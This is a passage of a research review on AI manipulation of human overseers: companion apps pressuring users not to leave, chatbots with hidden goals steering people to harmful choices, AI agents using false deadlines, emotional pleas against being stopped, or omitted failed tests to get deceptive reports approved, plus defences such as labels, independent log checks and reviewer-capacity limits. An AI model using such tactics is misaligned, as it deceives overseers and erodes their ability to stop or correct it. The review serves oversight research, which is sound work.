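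The researchers also ran simulated conversations in which another model played the participant. The rates were higher, at 64.5% and 22.3%, but only 1.9% when the model was told simply to help the person decide. An AI agent at work is usually told to finish a task rather than to persuade, so 1.9% may be closer to its normal rate, unless training has rewarded it for winning approval.

All these rates are approximate. The language model that counted the cues was right on 95% of clear examples, but it agreed with human raters on only 57% of harder cases.

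In everyday conversations, models seem to rely mostly on kinds of persuasion other than urgency and emotional appeals. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) found that models tried to persuade users in virtually all conversations, even when nobody had asked them to, but relied heavily on logic and numbers. They used emotion more when the subject was mental health. People answering similar questions on Reddit used negative emotions more than the models did.

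A model may also use urgency sparingly when it can choose from a list of manipulative tactics. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o such a list and a hidden goal of steering people towards a harmful choice. It used urgency in 3.0% of its replies about purchases and 0.3% of its replies about emotional problems. For guilt, the figures were 2.4% and 5.1%. It used tactics that made people feel good far more often, in 30% and 46% of replies.

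Researchers have documented emotional pressure on users from companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends, partners or confidants. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps responded when a user said goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said it was leaving.

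| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average is 37.4% excluding Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, hinted at something the user would miss by leaving, or role-played physically holding the user back.

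De Freitas and colleagues note that most of these companies earn more when users stay longer. The differences between apps suggest that design matters, but the audit can't show whether any company planned these replies. A chatbot playing a jealous lover may plead with a user because fictional characters do.

### Whether the cues add to a model's influence

The table shows how many people in Akbulut and colleagues' experiments switched sides, counting only those who initially leaned away from the option that the model or the cards favoured.

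| Subject | Cards | Model with a covert goal only | Model told to use manipulative cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On policy and finance, talking to either model changed many more minds than reading the cards did. The instruction to use manipulative cues added only about three percentage points in each area, and chance could explain both differences. With roughly 500 people in each policy group, the instruction's true effect in those groups could be anything from a fall of about three points to a rise of about ten.

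In health, the instruction clearly raised the share of people who switched, from 41% to 55%. In finance, it also raised the share who became much more committed to an option they already preferred, from 42% to 49%. But the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so we can't be sure how the models' behaviour differed elsewhere. The model with only a covert goal was also told not to deceive, so freedom to mislead may explain part of these gaps.

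Results also varied by country, especially between India and the other two, and by what the researchers measured. About 15% of people in each AI group gave up part of a bonus to support a policy campaign, compared with 12% of those who read the cards, a difference that could be due to chance. In finance, 60% to 62% of people in the AI groups staked bonus money on their chosen strategy, compared with 52% in the card group.

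Akbulut and colleagues also found that people were less likely to move towards the model's position when it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it had raised doubts about their sources of information or maligned a group. These correlations don't show that appeals to fear or guilt backfire, or whether false deadlines work.

The difficulty is that the model chose when to use each cue, and it may have used fear and guilt when a participant was already resisting. Suppose that 1,000 people are open to an argument and 1,000 are resistant, and that a fear appeal raises everyone's chance of changing their mind by five percentage points. If the model uses fear mainly on resistant people, the results could look like this.

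| | Open people who change their minds | Resistant people who change their minds | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a fear appeal | 65 of 100 (65%) | 100 of 400 (25%) | 165 of 500 (33%) |
| Without one | 540 of 900 (60%) | 120 of 600 (20%) | 660 of 1,500 (44%) |

In this invented example, fear helps the model with both kinds of people, but the overall figures make fear appear to hinder it. Differences between topics could mislead in the same way if some policies both invite frightening arguments and divide people more deeply. Akbulut and colleagues also tested many correlations without correcting for the number of tests, so some may be due to chance. Establishing whether the cue works would require assigning it at random.

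In a trial by Sabour and colleagues, 233 people considered either purchases or emotional problems, such as conflict with a friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI assistant for at least ten turns. The researchers randomly assigned each participant an assistant that was neutral, one that had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, or one that had the same goal and a list of tactics.

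| Assistant | Moved to a harmful purchase | Moved to a harmful way of coping |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden goal and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, 35.8% with the neutral assistant and 62.3% with the one that had a hidden goal, but the gap is large in both sets of figures. The list of tactics made no apparent difference.

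Emotional tactics could still be effective despite this result. The assistant without the list was also instructed to reason about the user's emotions and consider vulnerabilities linked to their personality, so it could have used emotional appeals too. The assistant with the list rarely used urgency, so the trial barely tested it. The products were also imaginary, and nobody lost money by choosing badly.

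*When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing urgency directly. Each of its 120 participants completed 12 tasks with AI replies, some neutral and some reworded to add one kind of pressure. One kind, "emotional urgency", combined scarcity, fear and time pressure. Participants averaged 0.53 on a "behavioural vulnerability" scale from 0 to 1 when they saw these replies, compared with 0.22 for neutral ones. Appeals to authority had a larger effect, at 0.58.

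These scores can't show whether urgency made people worse at detecting deception, because nobody had to judge whether a reply was true. The score adds together three other things, with a weight for each:

score = a × compliance + b × (1 − trust) + c × emotional reaction

Compliance means accepting the AI's suggestion, good or bad. The trust measure uses the change in participants' trust in AI, so losing trust seems to raise the score, even though that could be a sensible response to manipulation. An emotional message can also raise the score just by upsetting people.

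If the three weights are equal, the scale can rate someone who resists the AI as more vulnerable than someone who is fooled. Someone who rejects the suggestion (0), has little trust left in the AI (0.3, subtracted from 1 to give 0.7) and is very upset (0.9) scores (0 + 0.7 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.53, the same as the average for emotional urgency. Someone who calmly accepts a false claim (1), keeps trusting the AI (0.8, which becomes 0.2) and feels little (0.1) scores only 0.43.

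Asif and colleagues recorded whether participants accepted each suggestion, and those decisions would be more informative than the combined score. They also report two different correlations between manipulation strength and the vulnerability score, 0.71 and 0.90, which is another reason for caution.

### Emotional pressure on someone who wants to leave

The best evidence that emotional messages change behaviour comes from De Freitas and colleagues' experiments. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then sent a goodbye. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a reply modelled on those in the app audit. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to 10 minutes.

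| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Suggests that leaving would hurt the chatbot | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Suggests that the person is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Presses for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Role-plays physical restraint | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Hints at something left to reveal | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

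Every kind of pressure kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral reply did. The most effective one worked by arousing curiosity. Several others angered people, who wrote back to object. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed. In a repeat with 1,160 people, the curiosity tactic worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it doesn't seem to depend on a long relationship.

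People who stayed longer usually still meant to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had sent at least one more message, and about 75% of the participants said again that they were going. Around 43% were polite about it, and some reassured the chatbot that they had enjoyed its company.

An overseer who decides to stop an AI agent is in a slightly similar position. These results suggest that a plea from the agent might delay her for half a minute or draw her into an argument, which could matter if the agent is doing damage in the meantime. They don't show that it would persuade her to let the agent continue. A professional with a duty to intervene may feel less obliged to be polite than someone chatting with an AI companion.

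Emotional appeals could have more effect in longer relationships with an AI. Gausen's *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* describes a month-long trial by the UK AI Security Institute with 3,500 people. Over time, participants sought an AI's companionship more but enjoyed it less, and they became most attached to models that encouraged a relationship only moderately. Many overseers work with the same agent for longer than a month, though usually to complete tasks.

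### Whether people notice the manipulation

When asked for general feedback, most people in Sabour and colleagues' trial did not mention any ulterior motive. The researchers had not suggested that the assistant might be biased, so this is a rough measure of how often people notice such a motive unprompted.

| Assistant | Mentioned signs of hidden influence: purchases | Mentioned signs of hidden influence: emotional problems |
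|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0% | 2.5% |
| Hidden goal | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Hidden goal and list of tactics | 28.9% | 9.7% |

For purchases, the list of tactics may have made the assistant easier to catch without making it more persuasive. If so, crude pressure would help reviewers catch a manipulative system. But each group had only about 39 people, so 13.2% and 28.9% represent roughly five and eleven people. Between 76% and 87% of people still described the manipulative assistants as helpful.

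Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to rate their agreement that the model had given them a balanced and objective view. In the policy experiments, the average rating was 3.70 out of 5 for the model with only a covert goal and 3.50 for the one told to manipulate. Participants tended to consider both models fair, even though both were arguing for one side.

People may recognise manipulation without objecting to it. De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 other people a brief exchange with a companion app. These participants rated all five pressuring replies as more manipulative than a neutral one. Replies that seemed needy or controlling also made them more inclined to abandon the app and warn others about it. The curiosity tactic, which had kept people talking longest, had neither effect.

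If this pattern carries over to oversight, reviewers will tend to catch obvious, unpleasant emotional pressure and miss pressure that seems harmless. Training them to look for threats and pleading would then not address the pressure they are more likely to miss. But the participants were judging a single reply to a goodbye, which is very different from checking an agent's report.

### Whether plausible facts are a greater danger

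Some researchers think AI persuades mainly by making many factual claims. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the UK discuss politics with 19 language models. The researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight strategies in each conversation. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when it was simply told to be as persuasive as possible.

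That simple instruction worked better than deep canvassing, which uses longer personal conversations to change minds, or moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values. Across the strategies, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) likewise cites earlier studies in which emotional messages from language models persuaded people less than logical ones.

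A model that makes more claims may also make more false ones. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 62% of the claims by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% otherwise. The false claims did not seem to be what persuaded people, since another model made more inaccurate claims when told to fabricate information but was no more persuasive.

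A later paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested this explanation by limiting a model to human speed and message length. Models normally outperformed elite debaters, even after the debaters had practised against them. Under the limit, the model's average number of factual claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also changed the pace and length of the conversation, so the number of claims may not explain the whole effect.

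Participants were very poor at noticing which models misinformed them. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt it had lied or made things up. People also felt they learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Inaccuracy that people don't notice is probably a more serious problem for oversight than an emotional tone, because a reviewer can at least see the tone.

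Emotion and urgency may still matter. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that the effect of asking for facts varies between models. Deep canvassing and moral reframing are very different from fear or a false deadline. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, emotional wording made it harder for readers to identify bad reasoning, even though it barely made the conclusions more convincing.

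Political opinions are also a poor proxy for approvals. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite research showing that information-dense conversations were less effective at prompting political action, and that changes in attitude did not predict changes in behaviour. In Kircanski and colleagues' fraud experiment, arousal likewise changed people's willingness to buy but not their beliefs.

In another experiment in the 2026 paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and professional fundraisers each tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude, which was instructed to explain concretely what a donation would achieve, raised about 15 pence more per person than the fundraisers. People also rated it higher for stirring their emotions and making them anticipate regret. These ratings suggest that a factual argument can also be moving, though they may only reflect a general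 sense of having been persuaded.

Much of this influence fades. In the political experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. But this fading offers overseers little protection, because they may need to be persuaded only long enough to approve a request.

Urgency could make a report with many factual claims more dangerous by leaving a reviewer too little time to check them. Suppose one claim is false and the reviewer has time to check ten, chosen at random. She has an 83% chance of checking the false one if the report makes 12 claims, but only a 27% chance if it makes 37. A false deadline that left time for just five checks would reduce those chances to 42% and 14%, even if it didn't frighten her or make her worse at judging each claim.

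### The experiment that nobody seems to have done

No published experiment appears to have asked reviewers to judge a deceptive AI while randomly varying urgency or emotion. Studies of persuasion measure whether people change their opinions or choices, and the companion-app experiments measure how long people stay. Other research applies pressure to the AI instead of the reviewer. *AgentDecept* (2026), for example, tests how often AI agents behave deceptively under various kinds of pressure, and one of its analyses varies the timing of a notice from an authority to the agent.

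Gausen argues that automated tests can show whether a model produces persuasive messages, but not how those messages affect people, which depends on the person, the situation and how long the interaction lasts. She considers randomised trials with human participants the best way to measure those effects.

A trial could give skilled reviewers honest and deceptive reports from an AI agent, along with its logs. Researchers would randomly assign one of four versions of each report: plain, with a false deadline, with emotional wording, or with both. All reviewers would have the same amount of time. Some honest reports should also have real deadlines, because rejecting such reports in practice would do harm.

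The researchers would record whether each reviewer opened the logs, how long she spent on them, what she decided and why. The record of what she opened would show whether pressure stopped her from looking for evidence or made her misjudge what she found.

Unprompted detection is hard to measure more than once per person, because a reviewer who is asked whether a report seemed deceptive will start looking for deception. Researchers would therefore have to save that question until the end of an ordinary review session. They could then measure prompted detection in the same person by telling her that some reports are deceptive and giving her a further set to judge.

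The need for a single surprise makes the trial large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two detection rates, p and q, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

people. Suppose calm reviewers notice 8.6% of deceptive reports, the rate that Li and colleagues found among people who saw only an opening notice, and a false deadline reduces this to 5%. Each group would need about 760 people, or roughly 1,500 in total. Measuring false alarms would take about as many again to read honest reports, if each person reviewed only one before the question about deception.

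A sample of 3,000 is less than a third of what Akbulut and colleagues recruited, but their participants came from crowd-working sites. Finding 3,000 programmers or doctors would be much harder. Researchers could start with a smaller trial of prompted detection, where detection rates are higher and each person can judge many reports. That trial would not show how often hurried or upset reviewers think to check without a prompt.

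## Which changes to the review process help people catch deception?

The most promising change is to have reviewers check an AI's claims against records that the AI didn't write. This makes them better at telling honest reports from deceptive ones, while many other defences may only make them more suspicious. Some of those defences have done well in experiments, but often every message was manipulative, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have got a perfect score.

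### Training in lie detection

*Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) combined 30 studies comparing trained and untrained judges, 3,614 people in all. Training raised overall accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations, but the gain depended on what people learned.

| What the training taught | Studies | Gain in accuracy (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
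| Features of what people say | 7 | 0.65 |
| A mixture of methods | 9 | 0.34 |
| Body language and tone of voice | 10 | 0.28 |
| Nothing except whether each judgement was right | 4 | 0.19 |

If one unusual study is excluded, the gain from feedback is small enough that it could be due to chance. Sessions of 20 minutes or less did not help. Published studies reported larger gains than unpublished ones (0.37 compared with 0.20).

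In the 11 studies that reported lies and truths separately, accuracy on lies rose by 0.42 standard deviations, while accuracy on truths barely changed. Judges typically assessed about 20 statements. If half were lies, luck alone would give judges' scores on lies a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, so the gain was worth roughly 7 points. The average judge in Bond and DePaulo's data would then catch 54% of lies instead of 47%, and would still mistake 39% of truths for lies:

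d' = z(0.54) − z(0.39) ≈ 0.10 + 0.28 = 0.38

c = −[z(0.54) + z(0.39)] / 2 ≈ −[0.10 − 0.28] / 2 = 0.09

Her sensitivity would nearly double from 0.20, and her criterion would fall from 0.18. This training therefore seems to improve judgement as well as increase suspicion, without adding false alarms. But the improvement starts from a very low level, and if 10 of 1,000 AI outputs were deceptive, she would catch less than one more.

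Where deception is rare, teaching people the signs of truth may be more useful than teaching them the signs of lying. Hauch and colleagues found that courses on the signs of truth raised accuracy on truths by 0.78 standard deviations, while courses on the signs of lying did not raise it. Recognising more of the honest reports would spare an overseer many false alarms. However, every course on the signs of truth also taught features of what people say, so it's unclear whether the improvement came from the focus on truth or the focus on what people say.

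Little of this training would apply directly to AI. The best courses teach people to look for traces of real memories, which a language model can imitate. Training based on faces is no use for text, and may not work for people either. In *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues taught people to read fleeting facial expressions, but this didn't make them better at detecting lies. An overseer would probably gain more from learning how to read a log, since some of the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment didn't understand the evidence of a fault that was on their screens.

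### Training in manipulation

Another kind of training teaches people to recognise manipulative tactics before they meet them. It uses weak examples of the tactics, so psychologists call it inoculation, by analogy with vaccines. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five short videos of this kind, including one on emotional language (*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, 2022). Viewers became better at recognising the tactics and at telling trustworthy content from untrustworthy content.

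Critics object that training people to spot misinformation may just make them distrust everything. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five studies of two online games, *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*. When the true and false news items were comparable, players were no better at telling them apart after the games, but they called more items of both kinds false.

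A larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), reached the opposite conclusion after reanalysing 33 experiments with 37,025 people. Inoculation games and videos both made people better at telling misinformation from accurate information, without making them more suspicious in general. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* combined 42 studies and also found that inoculation made people believe false information less and true information slightly more.

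The dispute isn't over. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford points out that all 33 experiments came from the research group that promotes inoculation. If they shared a flaw, such as false news that was unrealistically easy to recognise, adding more of them would not remove it. He also describes an independent 2024 study in which inoculation made people more sceptical but no better at telling true from false. The larger analysis makes the games and videos look more effective than they did in 2023, but its results may depend on the kind of examples people judged.

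An overseer who can recognise emotional manipulation cannot necessarily recognise a falsehood. Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024), in *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, tested these abilities separately in five studies with 7,286 people, using true and false headlines, each with or without emotional manipulation. A video about emotional manipulation helped people spot the tactic, but it did not help them tell true headlines from false ones unless the researchers also drew their attention to accuracy. That improvement came from greater belief in true headlines, so a similar combination in oversight might lead overseers to reject fewer honest reports without catching many more deceptive ones.

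People may also fail to use the training unless someone asks them to. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) showed people a 90-second video about emotional manipulation while they scrolled through a simulated feed. Across four experiments with 3,832 people, the video reduced sharing of manipulative posts only when the whole feed was made up of artificial posts written to test that one tactic. It had no reliable effect when the feed included real posts or other kinds of manipulation. The researchers measured attention, likes and shares rather than belief, but an overseer's queue is more like the mixed feed than the artificial one.

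*Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* reports a trial on Instagram in which 60% of people who had watched a 19-second advertisement identified emotional manipulation in a headline, compared with 38% of those who had not. A similar gap remained five months later. But the quiz asked directly about a single manipulative headline, so people who had learned to answer "manipulation" to everything would have done just as well. Also, only about 1% of the users whom the researchers approached answered the quiz.

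### Labels that name the tactic

An interface can also point out manipulation as it happens. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 488 people who asked a chatbot for advice on topics such as managing money. The researchers had told the chatbot to steer everyone towards a harmful belief and to hide that aim. About half used an ordinary chat window. The others saw a notice after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply showed the kind of pressure (emotional, cognitive or social). Clicking on the tag highlighted the relevant phrase and brought up an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

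Participants rated how true the harmful belief was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Those without labels moved 15.3 points towards it, while those with labels moved 3.3.

This is a large effect, but it doesn't show that the labels made anyone better at telling manipulation from honest advice. Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so nobody could reject honest advice by mistake. People who saw the labels also rated the chatbot as less capable, reliable and ethical, which general distrust would also produce. The researchers tested the opening notice only together with the labels, so the notice alone may have caused much of the effect.

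The labels were also more accurate than they would probably be in practice. The chatbot had to choose a tactic before writing each reply, and the interface used that choice as the label. When a language model tried to identify tactics from the text alone, it barely agreed with two human annotators (a kappa of 0.01 to 0.11), who agreed only moderately with each other (0.35 to 0.49). An overseer can't rely on a deceptive system to disclose its tactics, so a practical version would need a much better detector.

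Labels led few people to look for evidence. In the conversations with labels, participants asked for sources or proof in only 1.1% of their messages and showed no resistance in about 40%. Participants disputed the chatbot's statements roughly six times as often as they questioned its motives.

### Warnings, pauses and answering first

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) compared simpler warnings, some of which required effort from the user. The 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation with a chatbot's help. At ten set points, the chatbot tried to influence them with tactics such as flattery, favouring one brand or claiming human memories. In some groups, a separate program monitored the conversation, and a cartoon dog barked when the program detected manipulation.

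| Warning during the conversation | Manipulated suggestions accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| One that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| One that people had to answer in writing | 63.0% |

Only the warning that people could dismiss clearly reduced acceptance. It appeared to work better than the compulsory reply, but with about 30 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance. There is no sign that writing a reply helped. Explaining the tactics before the conversation made no clear difference either.

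The warnings changed what people did without helping them recognise manipulation. Participants could flag any message they thought manipulative, yet 80% never flagged a manipulative one, and the groups did not differ significantly in how aware of manipulation they said they had been. The warnings may just have made people more reluctant to accept suggestions, a change of criterion that would also lead them to reject good advice. The acceptance rates cover only manipulated suggestions, so they can't show whether this happened, as with the alerts in Li and colleagues' experiment.

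A short pause may be useful if people have something to examine during it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite computer security research in which temporarily blocking a risky action made people two to three times as likely to make an informed decision. But in *The Source of the Truth Bias*, extra time to think did not reduce truth bias. Pauses lose their effect if they come too often, because people get used to repeated warnings. People are also more likely to disregard a warning that interrupts them in the middle of a task than one that comes at a convenient moment. A compulsory delay can do harm when the urgency is real, as when a brain scan shows bleeding.

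Another way to slow reviewers down is to make them commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Designers call steps like this cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which these functions reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations did, although people found the most effective versions frustrating. But Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a 373-person experiment on predicting violence by psychiatric patients in which three such measures failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations.

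Answering before seeing the AI's answer can raise a reviewer's sensitivity because it gives her a view of her own to compare with the AI's. In Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, it also seemed to protect people somewhat from the effects of hurry. But if her own answers are usually wrong and the AI's are usually right, she will reject a lot of good work.

A radiologist can read a scan before seeing the AI's verdict, but a reviewer can't work out on her own whether an agent's program passed its tests. She can, however, open the log before reading the agent's report, so that she knows what happened before the report can reassure or alarm her.

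### Checking against independent evidence

People are poor at judging honesty from how a message sounds, so it helps to base the decision on something else, such as the result of rerunning a test. That result is the same whether the agent's report was calm, desperate or beautifully written. The reviewer's ability to tell deceptive reports from honest ones then depends mainly on how good the test is.

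Suppose a reviewer who reruns the tests catches 95% of deceptive reports and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. Among 1,000 reports, 10 of them deceptive, she would catch nine or ten and wrongly flag about ten honest ones. If she instead judged the reports with the average accuracy found in lie detection experiments, she would flag 391 to catch five deceptive ones. The rates for the tests are invented, but they illustrate how a good check can catch more deception while raising fewer false alarms, which extra suspicion can't do.

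The evidence reviewers use must come from a source the AI system can't alter. If the system can edit its log, or writes the summary of it, reviewers are still relying on the system's own account.

The check also needs to be easy. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five experiments with 731 people in which explanations of an AI's advice reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than solving the problem. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) makes the same point about the effort of checking. A tool that shows the relevant lines of the log next to each claim may do more good than another reminder to be careful. Making the check compulsory would also help, because few of the people who saw manipulation labels asked for proof.

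Checking individual claims doesn't work well against selective emphasis. In the Paris task, the chatbot described one hotel warmly in two or three sentences and another in one plain sentence. The first hotel was more expensive and had lower ratings on Google. Participants could open both listings, but they might have found nothing false if they checked only what the chatbot had written. They needed to compare the prices and ratings, which the chatbot had not drawn attention to.

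An agent can mislead reviewers by leaving failed tests out of its report. A fixed form could make this harder by requiring the agent to state how many tests passed, failed and did not run. The reviewer would then see either a blank or a number to check against the log. The form would not help with problems its designers did not foresee.

Other claims are impossible to check before the decision. An agent may predict that waiting until tomorrow will lose customers, or base a recommendation on hundreds of documents. The reviewer can sometimes approve a smaller step that is easy to reverse, such as releasing a change to a few users first. Otherwise she has to choose between delaying and taking a risk, and even a skilled reading of the report won't tell her much about which is worse.

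### Limiting the number of cases

Even a good check fails if the reviewer is too tired to carry it out. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a mathematical model to show how sending more cases to a human reviewer could make a system less safe. A filter gives each of an agent's proposed actions a risk score. It allows low-scoring actions automatically and sends the rest to a person, who catches every dangerous action until she reaches her capacity, C. After that, her chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%. For case number n beyond her capacity, the chance is

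r(n) = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (n − C)

Turan applied the model to 125 deliberately difficult actions, with a reviewer capacity of 25. When all the actions went to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When 64% of the actions went to the reviewer, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, even though the filter allowed some of them without review.

For example, suppose an agent proposes 100 actions in a day, 10 of them dangerous, and the reviewer has the capacity to review 25. The filter is good but imperfect, so the 25 actions that look riskiest include seven dangerous ones, and the top 40 include nine. The dangerous actions are spread evenly through whichever set she reviews.

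| Actions she reviews | Dangerous ones among them | Her average chance of catching one | Caught | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7 | 100% | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| 40 | 9 | 94% | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 56% | 5.6 | 4.4 |

Having the reviewer check 40 of the 100 actions is safer than having her check 25, because the filter that selects them misses fewer dangerous ones and she is only slightly tired. Having her check all 100 is the worst choice, because by the 65th action she catches only one dangerous action in five and still has 35 left to review.

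Turan's result comes from a model, and it follows from a pattern of fatigue that Turan assumed instead of measuring in people. Real reviewers also make mistakes when they are fresh. In Yan's short experiment, fewer requests did not make people more careful. Fysh and Bindemann's students accepted more mismatched photographs as they went on, but their ability to tell matches from mismatches hardly changed. If tired reviewers mainly become readier to approve, a shorter queue would help by preventing that shift, but it would cause some extra false alarms compared with letting them tire.

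The order of the cases also matters. If the reviewer in the example saw the riskiest-looking actions first, she would catch about nine of the 10 dangerous ones even while reviewing all 100, because most of them would reach her before she was tired. A company can sort a batch of finished reports this way, but this is harder with an agent that stops and waits for permission before each step. In the model, four reviewers sharing the 100 actions would catch all 10 dangerous ones, but the company would have to pay four people.

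### Neutral wording and outside deadlines

If emotional wording distorts judgement, a company could have a second AI model rewrite each report in neutral language before anyone reads it. None of the experiments described here tested this on reviewers. Smith and colleagues suggest future work on stopping manipulation before it reaches the user.

Indirect evidence is mixed on whether having a second model rewrite reports in neutral wording would help people catch deception. In Chen and colleagues' study, people recognised slightly more faulty arguments in the original wording than in emotional versions, so neutral wording might help. But Phillips and colleagues found that people believed false headlines less when the wording was emotional. Removing the emotion from a deceptive report could therefore make it more convincing and hide a clue that something was wrong. The second model might also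 introduce its own mistakes, and it can't restore facts that the first one left out.

A safer review process might show the reviewer a neutral version of the report first and let her open the original after she has made a provisional decision. The original should remain available because the alarm in some reports is justified.

A simpler change is to have a manager or scheduling system, rather than the AI, set the deadline for each review. The screen could show that deadline beside the agent's report, so that a false claim of urgency would stand out. None of the experiments described here tested this either, but it should add few false alarms if the displayed deadlines are correct.

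A deadline set by someone other than the AI still has to leave enough time for the check. In Swaroop and colleagues' experiment, the researchers set the timers, and people copied more of the AI's mistakes under time pressure. Emergencies that an AI agent discovers first, such as a break-in to a company's network, need an exception. The agent could ask a second person to shorten the deadline, so that the reviewer doesn't have to judge both the urgency and the proposed action.

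## Can automatic lie detectors make up for human weakness?

Automatic lie detectors can help a reviewer decide which reports to examine closely, but none is reliable enough to replace her judgment. Their main advantage is that a false deadline can't make them skip part of their calculation. Emotional wording might still change their results, because detectors analyze either the message itself or activity inside the model that wrote it. None of the detector studies described below tested whether it does.

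### Detectors that read text

Text detectors, like Hartwig and Bond's formulas, combine several cues to separate lies from truths, but they automate the process. Researchers turn each statement into numbers, such as how often it uses certain words, and train a program called a classifier on them. In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) combined results for 3,653 classifiers from 25 years of research. Average accuracy, adjusted to an equal mix of truths and lies, was 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%). A classifier with that accuracy on both truths and lies would have a d' of about 1.31, compared with 0.20 for the people in Bond and DePaulo's data.

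Checklist methods average about 70% accuracy, and interviews that make lying more mentally demanding reach about 71%. Loconte and colleagues therefore suggest that verbal lie detection has a ceiling of 70% to 75%. Large language models have not exceeded it. Researchers mostly gave these models instructions without training them for the task, and the models were 1.2 percentage points less accurate than simple statistical classifiers.

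The ceiling may exist because lies leave few traces in words, as Hartwig and Bond's results suggest. Loconte and colleagues place more emphasis on poor data as an explanation. Only about 12% of the reports they reviewed used statements that researchers could fully verify. About a quarter used hotel reviews, with genuine ones taken from TripAdvisor and fake ones written by paid online workers. A classifier could score well on these by recognising where a review came from, even if it could not recognise a lie.

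Accuracy would probably be lower in a new job such as checking an AI agent's reports. It fell by up to 4.7 percentage points on average when researchers tested a classifier on a different set of statements, and in some studies it fell to chance when the subject changed. When 90% of statements were of one kind, the classifiers averaged 83.6% accuracy, which is worse than the 90% they would have scored by always giving the more common answer. The review covered only human lies.

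A company might instead ask a chatbot whether a report seems honest. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) tested whether psychological theories help language models make this kind of judgement. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged 700 statements, such as hotel reviews, court testimony and denials of cheating. In every trial they had the core principles of one of seven theories of deception, and in half the trials they also had six relevant passages from that theory's literature. Across 39,200 judgements, accuracy was 54.5% with the passages and 54.6% without them.

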